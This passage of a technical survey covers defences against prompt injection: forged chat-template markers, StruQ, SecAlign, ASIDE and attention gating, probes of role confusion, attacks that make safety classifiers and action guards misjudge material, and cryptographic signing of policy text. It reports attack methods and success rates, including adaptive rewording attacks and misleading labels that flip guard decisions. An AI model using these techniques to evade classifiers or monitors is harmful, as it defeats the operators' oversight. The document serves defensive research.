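| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

On three of the four models, most of the attack's success came from the reserved token. Zhan and colleagues suggest that during training these tokens appear only where a new turn really begins, so the model learns to treat them as a reliable signal. In support of this, all three models compared before and after instruction tuning favoured the reserved marker more after tuning. Qwen3-8B instead seems to infer from the wording that a new turn has begun. When the researchers suppressed its written reasoning, the success rate of the attack without reserved tokens fell from 75.3% to 35.8%.

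The search succeeded because a model responds to the embedding that a token's number selects, not to the number itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhan and colleagues left the forged marker in place but swapped its embedding for that of the most similar ordinary token, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. On three of the four models, the best spelling the search found used such neighbouring tokens. Yang and colleagues' condition rules out the exact reserved token, but not an ordinary token that the model treats in much the same way.

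The experiments in *Nameless Tokenization* seem at first to give a different answer. Its attacks planted an instruction in text that the model was supposed to classify or answer questions about. When forged markers made the instruction look like a user turn, it succeeded 99.9% of the time if the markers became reserved tokens and 92.8% if they remained ordinary text, averaged over five models. With no markers, it succeeded 62.4% of the time. Markers in ordinary text therefore raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points, and turning them into reserved tokens added only 7 more.

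The system message in those tests said nothing about ignoring instructions in the text. When Yang and colleagues added a warning to treat the user's message as data, the plain instruction succeeded only 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B. A forged turn with reserved tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time on Llama and 99.0% on Ministral, and removing the reserved tokens cut these rates to 50.0% and 23.3%. On Qwen3.8-27B, the success rate of forged tool results fell from 53.4% to 0.7%. The two studies are therefore compatible. Forging a marker adds little when a model already follows almost any text, but it can make a model follow text it has been warned to treat as data.

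Removing the reserved token can also help forged system messages succeed. When the real system message contained no warning, forgeries succeeded 68.0% of the time as ordinary text, compared with 46.9% with genuine markers. Yang and colleagues note that a forgery written as ordinary text remains inside the live user turn.

### Training models to respect the boundary

StruQ (2024) and its successor SecAlign (2025), both by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, reserve tokens to mark the boundary between instructions and data, filter those tokens out of incoming text, and train the model to ignore instructions in the data. This is narrower than the hierarchy training in the previous section, because text in the data has no authority even when nothing conflicts with it.

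*Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) sets out the training input as

x = (instruction marker) s₁ (data marker) d s₂

where s₁ is the real instruction, d is the data and s₂ is an instruction planted in the data. In the shop, s₁ might ask for a summary of an order note, d would be the note, and s₂ would be a sentence in it asking for a refund. Let y⁺ be the response that summarises the note and y⁻ the one that approves the refund. StruQ adjusts the model's weights θ to minimise

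−Σ log Pr(y⁺ | x; θ)

over the training examples, which makes the summary more likely. SecAlign also uses y⁻. It trains the model to prefer the summary to the refund, so the model learns from the response it should avoid as well as the one it should give.

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) reports that handwritten attacks almost never succeeded against StruQ or SecAlign. An existing method that automatically optimises the attacker's text succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign. The paper's new attack uses the model's weights to find added text that draws the model's attention to the planted instruction. It succeeded 75% of the time against a Mistral model with SecAlign and 57% against a Llama-3 model. The attacker in these tests knew the weights and the entire prompt, which an ordinary customer of the shop would not.

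An attacker doesn't need the weights, however. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, trained a small language model to reword planted instructions, rewarding it whenever the target model obeyed. They tested a later version of SecAlign on InjecAgent:

| Target model | Fixed attacks, SecAlign | Adaptive attacks, no defence | Adaptive attacks, SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 99% | 82% |
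| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 97% | 85% |

An operator relying on the fixed tests would have expected almost complete protection. But the attacker did need to train against the defended model. An attacker trained on the undefended Llama model succeeded against the SecAlign version only 4% of the time. Anyone can download these models and train against them, so this result should give an operator little reassurance unless the operator keeps its own fine-tuned weights private and limits repeated attempts.

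SecAlign also changed how Llama-3.3-70B handled trusted text. Shilov and colleagues found that its accuracy on school mathematics problems preceded by one worked example fell from 93.7% to 2.0%, because the model often answered the example instead of the question. In conversations with three independent tasks, it sometimes treated a later instruction as data for an earlier one. They suspect this happened because every training example had a single turn, and think more varied data might help. A refund agent that treats the shop's second instruction as data has also failed to separate policy from other text.

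### Marking every token in the embeddings

StruQ and SecAlign still rely on the model to carry information from a marker to all the words that follow it. Segment embeddings remove that step. In instructional segment embedding, or ISE, which Tong Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model learns one extra vector for each role and adds it to every token with that role. If E[x] is the usual embedding of token x and s_r is the vector for role r, the model receives

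E[x] + s_r

ASIDE, from Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector:

E[x] if x is part of an instruction

R · E[x] if x is part of the data

The rotation R splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). It has no learned parameters.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the word "refund" had the embedding (3, 1). ASIDE would leave it as (3, 1) in the shop's policy and rotate it to (−1, 3) in a customer's note. Both vectors have length √10, and they are at right angles because their dot product is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. If ISE instead added a learned data vector of (0.5, −0.5), the word in the note would become (3.5, 0.5), only about 10 degrees from the original. A larger learned vector could turn it further, but the angle would vary from word to word, whereas ASIDE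 turns every word by the same angle.

The customer's words determine which embeddings the model looks up, but only the harness controls whether the model rotates them. A forged closing marker can't undo the rotation, because the harness labels the marker's tokens as data too. In theory, a rotated data word could still match an unrotated policy word. In the two-number example, a data word with the embedding (1, −3) would rotate to (3, 1) and be indistinguishable from the shop's "refund". Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, so such a coincidence is far less likely, but the construction doesn't rule out a near match.

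Zverev and colleagues added the rotation to six existing models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. They compared these with standard models that had the same fine-tuning, boundary tokens, and a prompt explaining which part was data. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction when it appears in the instruction part but not when it appears in the data part. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B), while ISE did not consistently improve it.

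ASIDE also reduced the average success of fixed attacks hidden in data:

| Test | Standard model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, familiar data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, unfamiliar data | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the familiar StruQ data, the rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 43.3% to 41.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

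Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation itself was responsible. They took a trained ASIDE model and gave the planted instruction the embeddings used for instructions, leaving everything else unchanged. The model then carried out the planted instruction almost twice as often. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between models, because only the rotation differed.

Yang and colleagues later tested models that the ASIDE researchers had released, all built from the same base model. These are the results with standard tokenization:

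| Measure | No embedding mark | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attacks | 86.1% | 85.1% | 74.7% |
| Plain planted instruction succeeds | 7.4% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| Forged user turn succeeds | 61.1% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Forged system message succeeds | 98.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% |

ASIDE stopped all of these attacks but lowered accuracy by 11.4 points. ISE did much better here than in the original comparison, at least against forged turns. Both tests used fixed attacks, which SecAlign had also resisted almost perfectly.

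Zverev and colleagues limited their work on ASIDE to single exchanges, where it is clear what counts as data. Shilov and colleagues tried several ways of adapting it to gpt-oss-20b for use in agents. The best version completed only 10% of the ordinary tasks in AgentDojo and almost none in three other agent benchmarks, because it couldn't produce usable tool calls. An agent with this problem would be safe from forged instructions mainly because it couldn't carry out actions such as issuing refunds.

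### Carrying the mark into the model's attention

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) argue in *Origin Is All You Need* that labelling tokens is not enough, because a model has to learn what a label means and the label's effect can fade over many layers. Their design labels each token with one of four origins (operator, assistant, user or external source) and adds a learned vector for that origin, as ISE does. It also adds a term to the attention calculation in every layer to reduce how much the assistant's tokens draw on external ones. They report attack success near zero on four datasets, with usefulness close to the original model's.

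Shilov and colleagues change only the attention. A language model has many attention heads, components that each set how much every earlier token contributes to the current one. Their method gives each head a small set of adjustable gates, one for each pairing of trusted, untrusted and template text. If the match between the current token and an earlier token j gives a score of aⱼ, the head normally gives token j a weight proportional to exp(aⱼ). With the gate it becomes

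exp(aⱼ) × σ(g)

where g is the learned setting for that pair of text types and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a head gives equal weight to one token in the shop's instruction and one in the order note. If the gate is 1 for trusted text and 0.01 for untrusted text, the instruction's share rises from 50% to 1/1.01, or about 99%. Other heads can keep their gates open, so the model can still use the note to find out what the customer bought.

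Training adjusted only 46,080 parameters in Llama-3.3-70B and left the original weights unchanged. The strongest rewording attack succeeded 1% of the time against this model, compared with 82% against SecAlign. On gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 10% and 85%. An attacker trained for the purpose succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model without the gates.

These are the best results against adaptive attacks among the methods here, but one attacker still reached 36% against the gated version of gpt-oss-20b when the model used less reasoning. An attacker with access to the weights reached 50% and needed only about three times as much computation as before. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, the gates reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model completed from 33.7% to 18.3%. With the gates, gpt-oss-20b flagged planted instructions in emails 3.1% of the time instead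 of 11.0%, so an operator might hear about fewer attempted attacks.

### Testing whether models use role markers

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the effect of role markers inside ordinary models. They took passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, assistant and tool. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict the role of each token. The words were the same under every role, so the probe could learn only what the markers changed. For a token t with activations h_t, its output includes

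CoTness(t) = P(reasoning | h_t)

the probability that the token belongs to the model's reasoning, or chain of thought.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation marked as user text. In that last case, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2% probability of being user text. Although the probe was never trained on differences in style, reasoning-like wording produced the same internal pattern as a reasoning marker, and the wording had the stronger effect when it conflicted with the marker.

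The same thing happened with user text in all four models they probed: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Messages from 200 real conversations still registered as user text with 76–88% probability after the researchers marked them as tool output. They found that the later a token came, the less it registered as system text, and that inserting system markers didn't change this. If this holds more widely, the last rules in a long policy may have less authority for the model than the first, even though the same markers enclose both.

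Ye and colleagues then tested whether the confusion predicted behaviour. An attack that added text imitating the model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When another model rephrased the imitation without its characteristic style, success fell to 10%. In another test, an agent summarised web pages that contained a fixed command to send out a private file, introduced in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the probe gave it the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% in the group with the highest. An introduction that makes a command look like a user's could also make it more persuasive in other ways, so this doesn't prove that role confusion caused every success. But the probability still predicted success among introductions that claimed the same role.

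Leong reports a seemingly opposite result. In the study's October 2026 revision, probes identified whether text came from the system, a user, a retrieved document or memory with 97.5–100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The models were Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and Gemma-3-27B.

Leong's controls show that this implies little. The probes' accuracy was already close to perfect before the models' layers had processed the text, so the probes could rely on visible formatting. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters. The probes also told nonsense labels apart as easily as meaningful ones.

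In a further experiment on the Qwen and Llama models, Leong kept the role markers, position and quotation marks constant and varied only whether the wording attributed an instruction to the user or to a retrieved document. The probes again distinguished the two sources well, but they also perfectly separated two phrasings that attributed the instruction to the same source. Following a rule fixed in advance, Leong stopped the test as uninterpretable, because the probes could have succeeded by recognising particular phrases, without any general representation of where text came from.

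A probe is also a separate classifier, and it can pick up information that the model never uses. To test whether the models use this information, Leong shifted the activations of seven models along the direction associated with source markers. In 1,895 trials, this never changed whether the response mentioned the tool in question. The result is weak evidence in either direction, because mentioning a tool isn't the same as calling it, and because on five of the models the method failed checks meant to show that it could affect the response at all.

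The two studies addressed different questions. Leong's main experiment shows that a marker leaves a detectable trace, while Ye and colleagues show that other cues can outweigh it when they point to a different role. The clearest evidence about behaviour comes from experiments that changed only the marker. Swapping ASIDE's embeddings, or turning a reserved token into ordinary ones, changed what models did with identical words. So a genuine marker can give text authority, but models can also treat unmarked text as authoritative because of its wording.

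There is less evidence from newer models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) retrained role probes on recent Qwen and Gemma models and measured how strongly untrusted text registered as system text, an adaptation it calls exploratory. The measure was moderately predictive, scoring between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shilov and colleagues repeated the original method on gpt-oss-20b and again found that the model often failed to represent tool outputs as tool outputs. Their gates improved this and made planted instructions register less as user text, which fits the theory that role confusion contributes to the attacks.

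The four models in the original study had between 20 and 120 billion parameters. Researchers outside the companies cannot probe the largest closed models in this way, so they have to use behavioural tests instead. Imitated user messages worked in Edelman and colleagues' tests, which suggests that at least some newer models still infer roles from wording.

### Unforgeable marks and heeded marks

An operator can prove that a mark is unforgeable by examining the software that converts text into tokens. The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, and it remains valid if the operator switches to a model that behaves differently, provided the software handles the new tokenizer correctly. However, the operator can only estimate from tests how reliably a model follows the mark, and that estimate may change with the model, the prompt, the amount of reasoning and the attacker's skill.

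A marker can be impossible to forge without the model relying on it, or the reverse. With nameless tokenization, no customer could forge a reserved token for gpt-oss-20b, but in Yang and colleagues' tests a forged user turn succeeded every time, even when the system message warned the model to treat the user's text as data. Llama-3.1-8B responds strongly to its markers, which is useful if only the harness can insert them but dangerous if customers can type them. Training a model to respond to a marker therefore makes it more important to prevent forgeries.

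The refund agent needs both properties, and the shop should start with the encoder because fixing it takes little work and the result is certain. But the fix doesn't guarantee that the agent will respect the $200 limit. To enforce the limit, the shop would have to either rely on a model trained to use the mark and accept the remaining failure rate, or check the payment outside the model.

Even a mark with both properties shows the model only how the harness classified the text. Shilov and colleagues point out that their gates don't determine which sources deserve trust. The mark, like a role label, would therefore give an intruder's altered refund limit the same status as the real one.

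## Protecting the policy given to a safety classifier

A refund agent reads customers' notes only to find out what they bought, so it can ignore any instructions in them. A safety classifier can ignore less, because its whole task is to judge what people write. Suppose the shop also publishes product reviews and uses a classifier to hold back those that threaten its staff. The harness puts the shop's rule and the review into the same input, and the author of a threatening review wants the classifier to call it harmless. The classifier has to base its verdict on the review without letting the review change the rule.

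A successful attack on a classifier is also hard to notice, because the classifier returns "safe", as it does for most reviews, and the shop publishes the threat unchanged. By contrast, an agent that follows a planted instruction does something visible, such as paying out $450.

### Three places for the policy

Shieldstral, a small classifier from the French company Mistral AI, receives its policy in plain-text fields. According to Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the user message holds an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the document to judge. Only ordinary text marks where one field ends and the next begins. The model produces raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no, which the harness converts to

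s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The harness flags the document if s is above 0.5. If z_yes is 2 higher than z_no, for example, s is about 0.88.

A classifier could score well by flagging anything unpleasant, whatever policy question it is given. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier on the same text paired with different questions. They tested it on similar distinctions, such as answering "no" when the question is about physical harm but the text is about kidnapping. Shieldstral's F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 91.3%. So the model's answers do depend on its policy, at least when nobody is trying to mislead it.

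OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard separates the policy more fully from the material being classified. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the policy in the system message and the material in the user message, with reserved role markers between them. OpenAI also trained the model on the instruction hierarchy. The model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 94.1% on Calvi and colleagues' test.

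That training worked less well than the design suggests. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test where the system message forbids a certain phrase unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to get the model to say it anyway. The smaller model scored 0.512 out of 1 and the larger one 0.728. Both did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from, which scored 0.639 and 0.780, and OpenAI doesn't know why.

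This tested conversation rather than moderation. OpenAI considers the hierarchy less important for these models because it doesn't recommend them for chatting with end users. But end users often write the material a classifier judges, so the result matters to the shop even if no customer talks to the classifier. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can misstate the policy it was given, so a moderator can't treat it as proof of which rules the model applied.

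Meta's Llama Guard starts from a list of 14 categories, such as violent crimes and privacy, instead of a policy written by the operator, though operators can rewrite the category descriptions. The harness includes the list in every input. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the tags around the list and the conversation as normal text, not special tokens.

| | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Llama Guard 4 |
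|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Instruction and question in plain-text fields | System message | Default category list, which operators can edit |
| What separates it from the material | Ordinary text | Reserved role markers | Ordinary text |
| Output | Yes/no score | Reasoning, then a label | Safe or unsafe, with categories |
| F1 on WildGuardTest prompts, a public benchmark | 88.1% | 87.3% | 74.3% |

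Mistral AI measured the scores in the last row, which come from tests without any attempt to imitate the classifier's input.

### Training a classifier to judge all of the material

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that material imitating a classifier's own input can change which text the classifier judges, even when the material is behind a role boundary. Simple precautions did little to protect Shieldstral. A warning in the policy to disregard instructions in the material made no difference, and the attack still succeeded 88–93% of the time when the material was escaped or fenced off. Keeping the policy's question secret didn't help either.

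Kanwat then enclosed the material between two reserved tokens that no text inside it could produce. The tokens didn't help, because Shieldstral had never learned to use them. It cleared 76.8% of the items that it would have flagged if not for the attack, compared with 75.0% without the tokens.

What worked was training the classifier to score the material no lower than its most harmful part. Let f₀ be the score from a frozen copy of the original classifier, c the complete material, and S(c) the set of segments that make it up. The training target is

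target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) over all s in S(c) )

Suppose a threatening review scores 0.97 on its own. Its author adds a harmless passage that scores 0.02, along with text that misleads the classifier, and the score for the whole falls to 0.04. The target is max(0.04, 0.97, 0.02) = 0.97, so training pushes the score for the whole back up. Suppose instead that two passages score 0.2 and 0.3 separately but 0.8 together, because the threat is clear only when someone reads both. The target is 0.8, because the formula includes the score for the whole. An ordinary review has no separate segments and keeps its original score.

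The researcher generates the attacks used in training, so they know where the segments begin and end. The finished classifier doesn't need that information and judges the material in one pass. Kanwat used 16,250 examples, including harmless forms, chat logs and lists of questions and answers, so that the model wouldn't learn to flag text just because it contains labels. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

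Kanwat compared this with two defences that need no training. One flags any material containing text that looks like part of a classifier's input. The other splits the material at such text, scores each piece and uses the highest score. The attacks in the table differ from those used in training.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmful items caught, no attack | Harmless items flagged | Harmless forms, logs and similar flagged |
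|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Boundary tokens only | 76.8% | 47.8% | 5.4% | 6.8% |
| Flag suspicious text | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 58.6% |
| Score pieces separately | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| Training | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% |
| Training and boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% |

Both untrained defences depend on a list of patterns, and nearly all the attacks that got past them used patterns not on that list. The filter would also be a nuisance for the shop, since customers often paste order forms and chat logs into their messages.

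The trained classifier raised few extra false alarms. It flagged harmless text that happened to resemble its input 0.7% of the time, up from 0.2%. However, the harmless forms and logs in the test followed the same templates as those in training, so the classifier might flag more harmless documents in unfamiliar formats. The samples were also too small to rule out that combining training with boundary tokens lowered the share of harmful items caught by up to 5 percentage points.

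False alarms rose much more on another classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B. The same training cut successful attacks on it from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised false alarms on harmless imitations from 2.4% to 22.5%. Kanwat doesn't know why. An operator would have to measure the false alarm rate on its own classifier before relying on the Shieldstral figures.

Training on the maximum was important. Kanwat also trained a version to reproduce the score of the original item alone, and it resisted the attacks almost as well. But when the original item was harmless and the added passage was harmful, this version flagged only 0.8% of cases, because it had learned to disregard the addition, while the version trained on the maximum flagged all of them.

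### Searches that adapt to the defence

As with SecAlign in the previous section, fixed attacks made the defence look stronger than it was. Kanwat gave an attacker access to the trained classifier's score and 300 tries per item. The attacker's search cleared 47 of 50 items, or 34 when boundary tokens were added. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped. The comparison uses one training run with the tokens and one without, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the tokens add little overhead.

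For 26 of the 47 items, the search could also succeed with ordinary harmless text that didn't imitate the classifier's input. Much of the remaining weakness is therefore a general sensitivity to surrounding text, which no marker around the policy would remove.

The attacker's access to scores also matters. When Kanwat added harmless text chosen without looking at any scores, the trained classifier cleared 6% of items, compared with 28% for the original. An operator can therefore make a search harder by returning only a verdict. A patient attacker could still learn something from the verdicts, but Kanwat didn't test how much.

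All these attack rates count only items that the classifier flags without an attack, and Shieldstral caught only about 47% of harmful items without one. If the rates carried over to the shop, the original classifier would catch about 470 of 1,000 threatening reviews, or 118 if every author used one of the fixed attacks. The trained classifier would catch roughly 460 either way. Both classifiers would miss more than 500 threats even if no author used an attack.

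Training against the original classifier's scores can't fix this, because it preserves the original's mistakes. Kanwat also trained a version on the correct labels, which caught 83–85% of harmful items but flagged 13–15% of harmless ones. This version also missed more than 90% of the harmful passages added to harmless items.

The share of violations a classifier misses depends heavily on the subject. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on rules taken from over 150 published policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of violations in cybersecurity, 29.0% in code generation and 3.4% under the EU's data protection law. A shop can't infer from a good average score that a classifier will enforce its particular rule.

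### Verdicts that follow labels or irrelevant text

Some classifiers can ignore the written policy even when nobody attacks them. A typed decision model returns a probability for each of several options instead of generating text. Each option has a short label, such as "hold", and a written definition, such as "the review threatens a member of staff". The definition states the policy, and the label should only identify the answer.

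*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) reports tests of one such model, LAYA-TD. The model was about 85% accurate on ordinary tasks, both with its definitions and with all of them deleted. On a test where only the definitions contained the rule, replacing meaningful labels with A and B raised accuracy by 15 points.

They traced the problem to the software that assembles the input. LAYA's software gives the network both the label and the definition, while the software for another model, VON, gives only the definition. Removing the labels from LAYA's input made its answers completely independent of them. Adding labels to VON's input lowered its accuracy from 85.1% to 22.8% when a label contradicted its definition. Neither change altered the weights, so an operator who controls this software can fix the problem without retraining.

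Jev, the commercial model that introduced this design in September 2026, is also sensitive to option names. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun and Shi (2026) tested Jev and two open-weight models by swapping the definitions attached to the option names. The swap changed decisions up to 70.4 percentage points more often when the names were "yes" and "no" than when they were 0 and 1.

In *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026), Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram used such models to approve or block an agent's actions. One policy prohibited irreversible actions that the user hadn't approved. LAYA-TD blocked every prohibited action at first, but allowed 63% of them after the researchers added six lines of server log text unrelated to the policy. The same amount of log text had no effect on VON under that policy, but under another policy it made VON allow 94% of the actions it had correctly blocked.

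Misleading labels did more damage. With them, the four models that receive labels allowed 93–100% of prohibited actions, while the two that don't receive labels were unaffected. An attacker would need to change a label to exploit this, but some harnesses load labels from a configuration file or accept them from an outside tool. Changing a label there could reverse a decision without altering the written rule.

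Larger language models that judge agents' behaviour follow a written policy more closely, though not perfectly. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) reworded policies, and three human annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. Up to 9.1% of verdicts changed, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts changed no more than rerunning would explain, so stronger models may largely solve this problem. Even so, 31% of the changes in its verdicts were on clear cases under equivalent policies, where the verdict should have stayed the same.

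Rewording the material has mixed effects. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that English typos, style changes and paraphrases changed the verdicts of general-purpose models by at most 1.4 points more than a control did. Translation had a larger effect. But *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that softer wording systematically made requests appear less harmful to monitors, even when the intent stayed the same. Both findings can hold if these models tolerate changes of style but rely on explicit language to recognise harm.

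### What a deployer can rely on

Sending uncertain decisions to a person may catch few of the mistakes that attacks cause. *One Word Opens the Gate*, by Azizi and colleagues, examined 1,410 decisions that attacks had reversed. The average distance from the 50% threshold was 0.149 before the attack and 0.151 afterwards, so the wrong answers had about the same confidence as the right ones. Sending the least certain 10% of normal traffic for review reduced the share of prohibited items allowed under attack only from 60% to 54%.

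A better check for typed decision models is to ask the same question twice, changing the labels but not the definitions. If the probabilities differ, the labels are influencing the decision. The test needs no access to the weights and no correctly labelled examples, but it doesn't measure the effect of irrelevant text in the material.

For some rules, the operator can use ordinary code instead of a classifier. Azizi and colleagues converted the relevant parts of each action into values that code could compare, and the code made the right decision every time on all six of their policies. However, they had built the benchmark so that those values were available. Code can check the shop's $200 limit in the same way, but it cannot determine whether a review is threatening by comparing such values.

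The shop can use a trained classifier to reduce the number of reviews that staff have to read, but shouldn't decide what to publish based on its verdict alone. Kanwat likewise advises deployers to train the classifier and never act on its verdict alone. Staff also need to check a sample of the reviews that the classifier clears, since checking only the flagged ones would never reveal the threats it misses.

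None of this protects the shop if someone changes the stored policy. Weng and colleagues replaced strict policies with lenient ones covering the same risks, and 32–71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. An intruder could get the same result by softening a few words in the policy file. Like the refund agent, the classifier can't distinguish such an edit from an approved one. Ordinary software could detect the edit by checking a digital signature on the policy before loading it.

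## Signing policy text and checking it outside the model

If an intruder raises the shop's refund limit from $200 to $2,000, the model can't detect the change, but a few lines of ordinary code can, before the model receives any text. In this sense, a policy is authentic if code has verified who approved it, and the harness accepts only authentic policies. Code can check a digital signature without interpreting the policy, so persuasive wording doesn't help a forgery pass.

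Software companies have long signed their programs. Tretyakov (2026), in *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents*, proposes doing the same for text given to a language model. A checkpoint intercepts each text and passes it to the model only after verifying its signature against a list of accepted public keys. Some companies already sign instructions for agents. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a signature that covers a skill's whole directory, including its scripts and reference files. If it covered only the main instruction file, an intruder could change a script that the file tells the agent to run, and the signature would still be valid.

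### Signing the refund policy

The shop has to fix the policy's exact bytes before anyone can sign it. Two files can look identical on screen but differ in their line endings or the encoding of an accented letter, and either difference changes the hash. One solution is to convert every policy to a canonical form, a layout that allows only one way to write each record. Version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, does this for the cards on which agents list their abilities. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it applies RFC 8785, a standard that fixes field order and spacing, before anyone signs the card. The shop could instead sign the file's bytes as they are and have the harness verify those bytes before interpreting them. That is probably safer, because it doesn't depend on two programs agreeing on every detail of the layout.

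The record that the shop signs contains more than the rule itself:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type | Policy text for a language model |
| Identifier | refund-limits |
| Version | 42 |
| Intended system | Refund agent, retail website |
| Expires | 31 January 2027 |
| Text | Refunds above $200 need approval from a member of staff. |

The type stops an intruder from passing off another document that finance has signed, such as a discussion draft, as a policy. The intended system matters because the shop's wholesale branch might have a genuine policy with a limit of $5,000, which an intruder could otherwise substitute.

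The signed string should also show where each field ends. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) signs a hash of the text joined directly to its metadata, with nothing marking the boundary between them. Two different ways of dividing the same characters would therefore share a signature. Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity.

Call the complete record m. The head of finance hashes it and signs the hash with a private key:

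h = H(m)

σ = Sign(k_private, h)

The signing program can screen out some mistakes before signing. For example, *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that never signs expired records or records that break a policy.

The record and its signature can then travel through any channel, even a database that an intruder controls, because the harness will check what comes out. Each time it assembles a prompt, it loads a record m′ with a signature σ′ and tests whether

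Verify(k_public, H(m′), σ′) = true

The harness also checks that the identifier and intended system are the ones it expects, that the version is no lower than the highest it has accepted before, and that the expiry date hasn't passed. If any check fails, the agent doesn't start, and staff handle refunds until someone finds the cause. A missing signature also has to count as a failure, or an intruder could get past the check by deleting the signature. The harness shouldn't silently fall back on default text either, because an intruder could then remove the shop's limit by damaging the file.

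If the intruder changes $200 to $2,000 in the database, verification fails because the altered record no longer has the hash that finance signed. Copying a signature from another policy doesn't help, because that signature matches only the other policy's hash.

Signing and verifying take very little time. Peh measured 2.24 milliseconds per request for two passages, or 0.043% of the total running time. Developers are more likely to forget the check than to find it too slow. AG2, a framework for building agents, supports signatures on A2A cards, but according to AG2's *Card Signing*, signing and verifying are separate options that developers have to turn on. A team that turned on only signing would produce a valid signature for every policy but get no protection, because nothing would check the signatures.

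### Old policies with genuine signatures

A signature check alone doesn't stop a replay. If an intruder restores version 17 of the policy, which finance signed two years ago with a limit of $500, the signature is still valid and the harness loads the old limit.

People who distribute software have worked on this problem for years, since an attacker would often like to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. The Update Framework's *Security*, part of the documentation for an open specification that began in 2009, lists several attacks that use only genuine files. Four of them carry over directly to the refund agent:

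| Attack | What the intruder does | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Restores version 17 with its $500 limit | Comparing the version with the highest one accepted so far |
| Freeze | Blocks version 43, which lowers the limit to $100, so the harness keeps loading version 42 | The expiry date |
| Mix-and-match | Combines the current limit with last year's warranty instructions | A signed list of the versions that belong together |
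| Wrong file | Supplies the wholesale branch's policy | The identifier and intended system |

Version numbers don't stop a freeze, because a harness that has never received version 43 can't detect that it is missing. They also depend on the harness's record of which versions it has accepted. A new server, or one restored from a backup, may have no record of version 42 and will then accept version 17 unless version 17 has expired.

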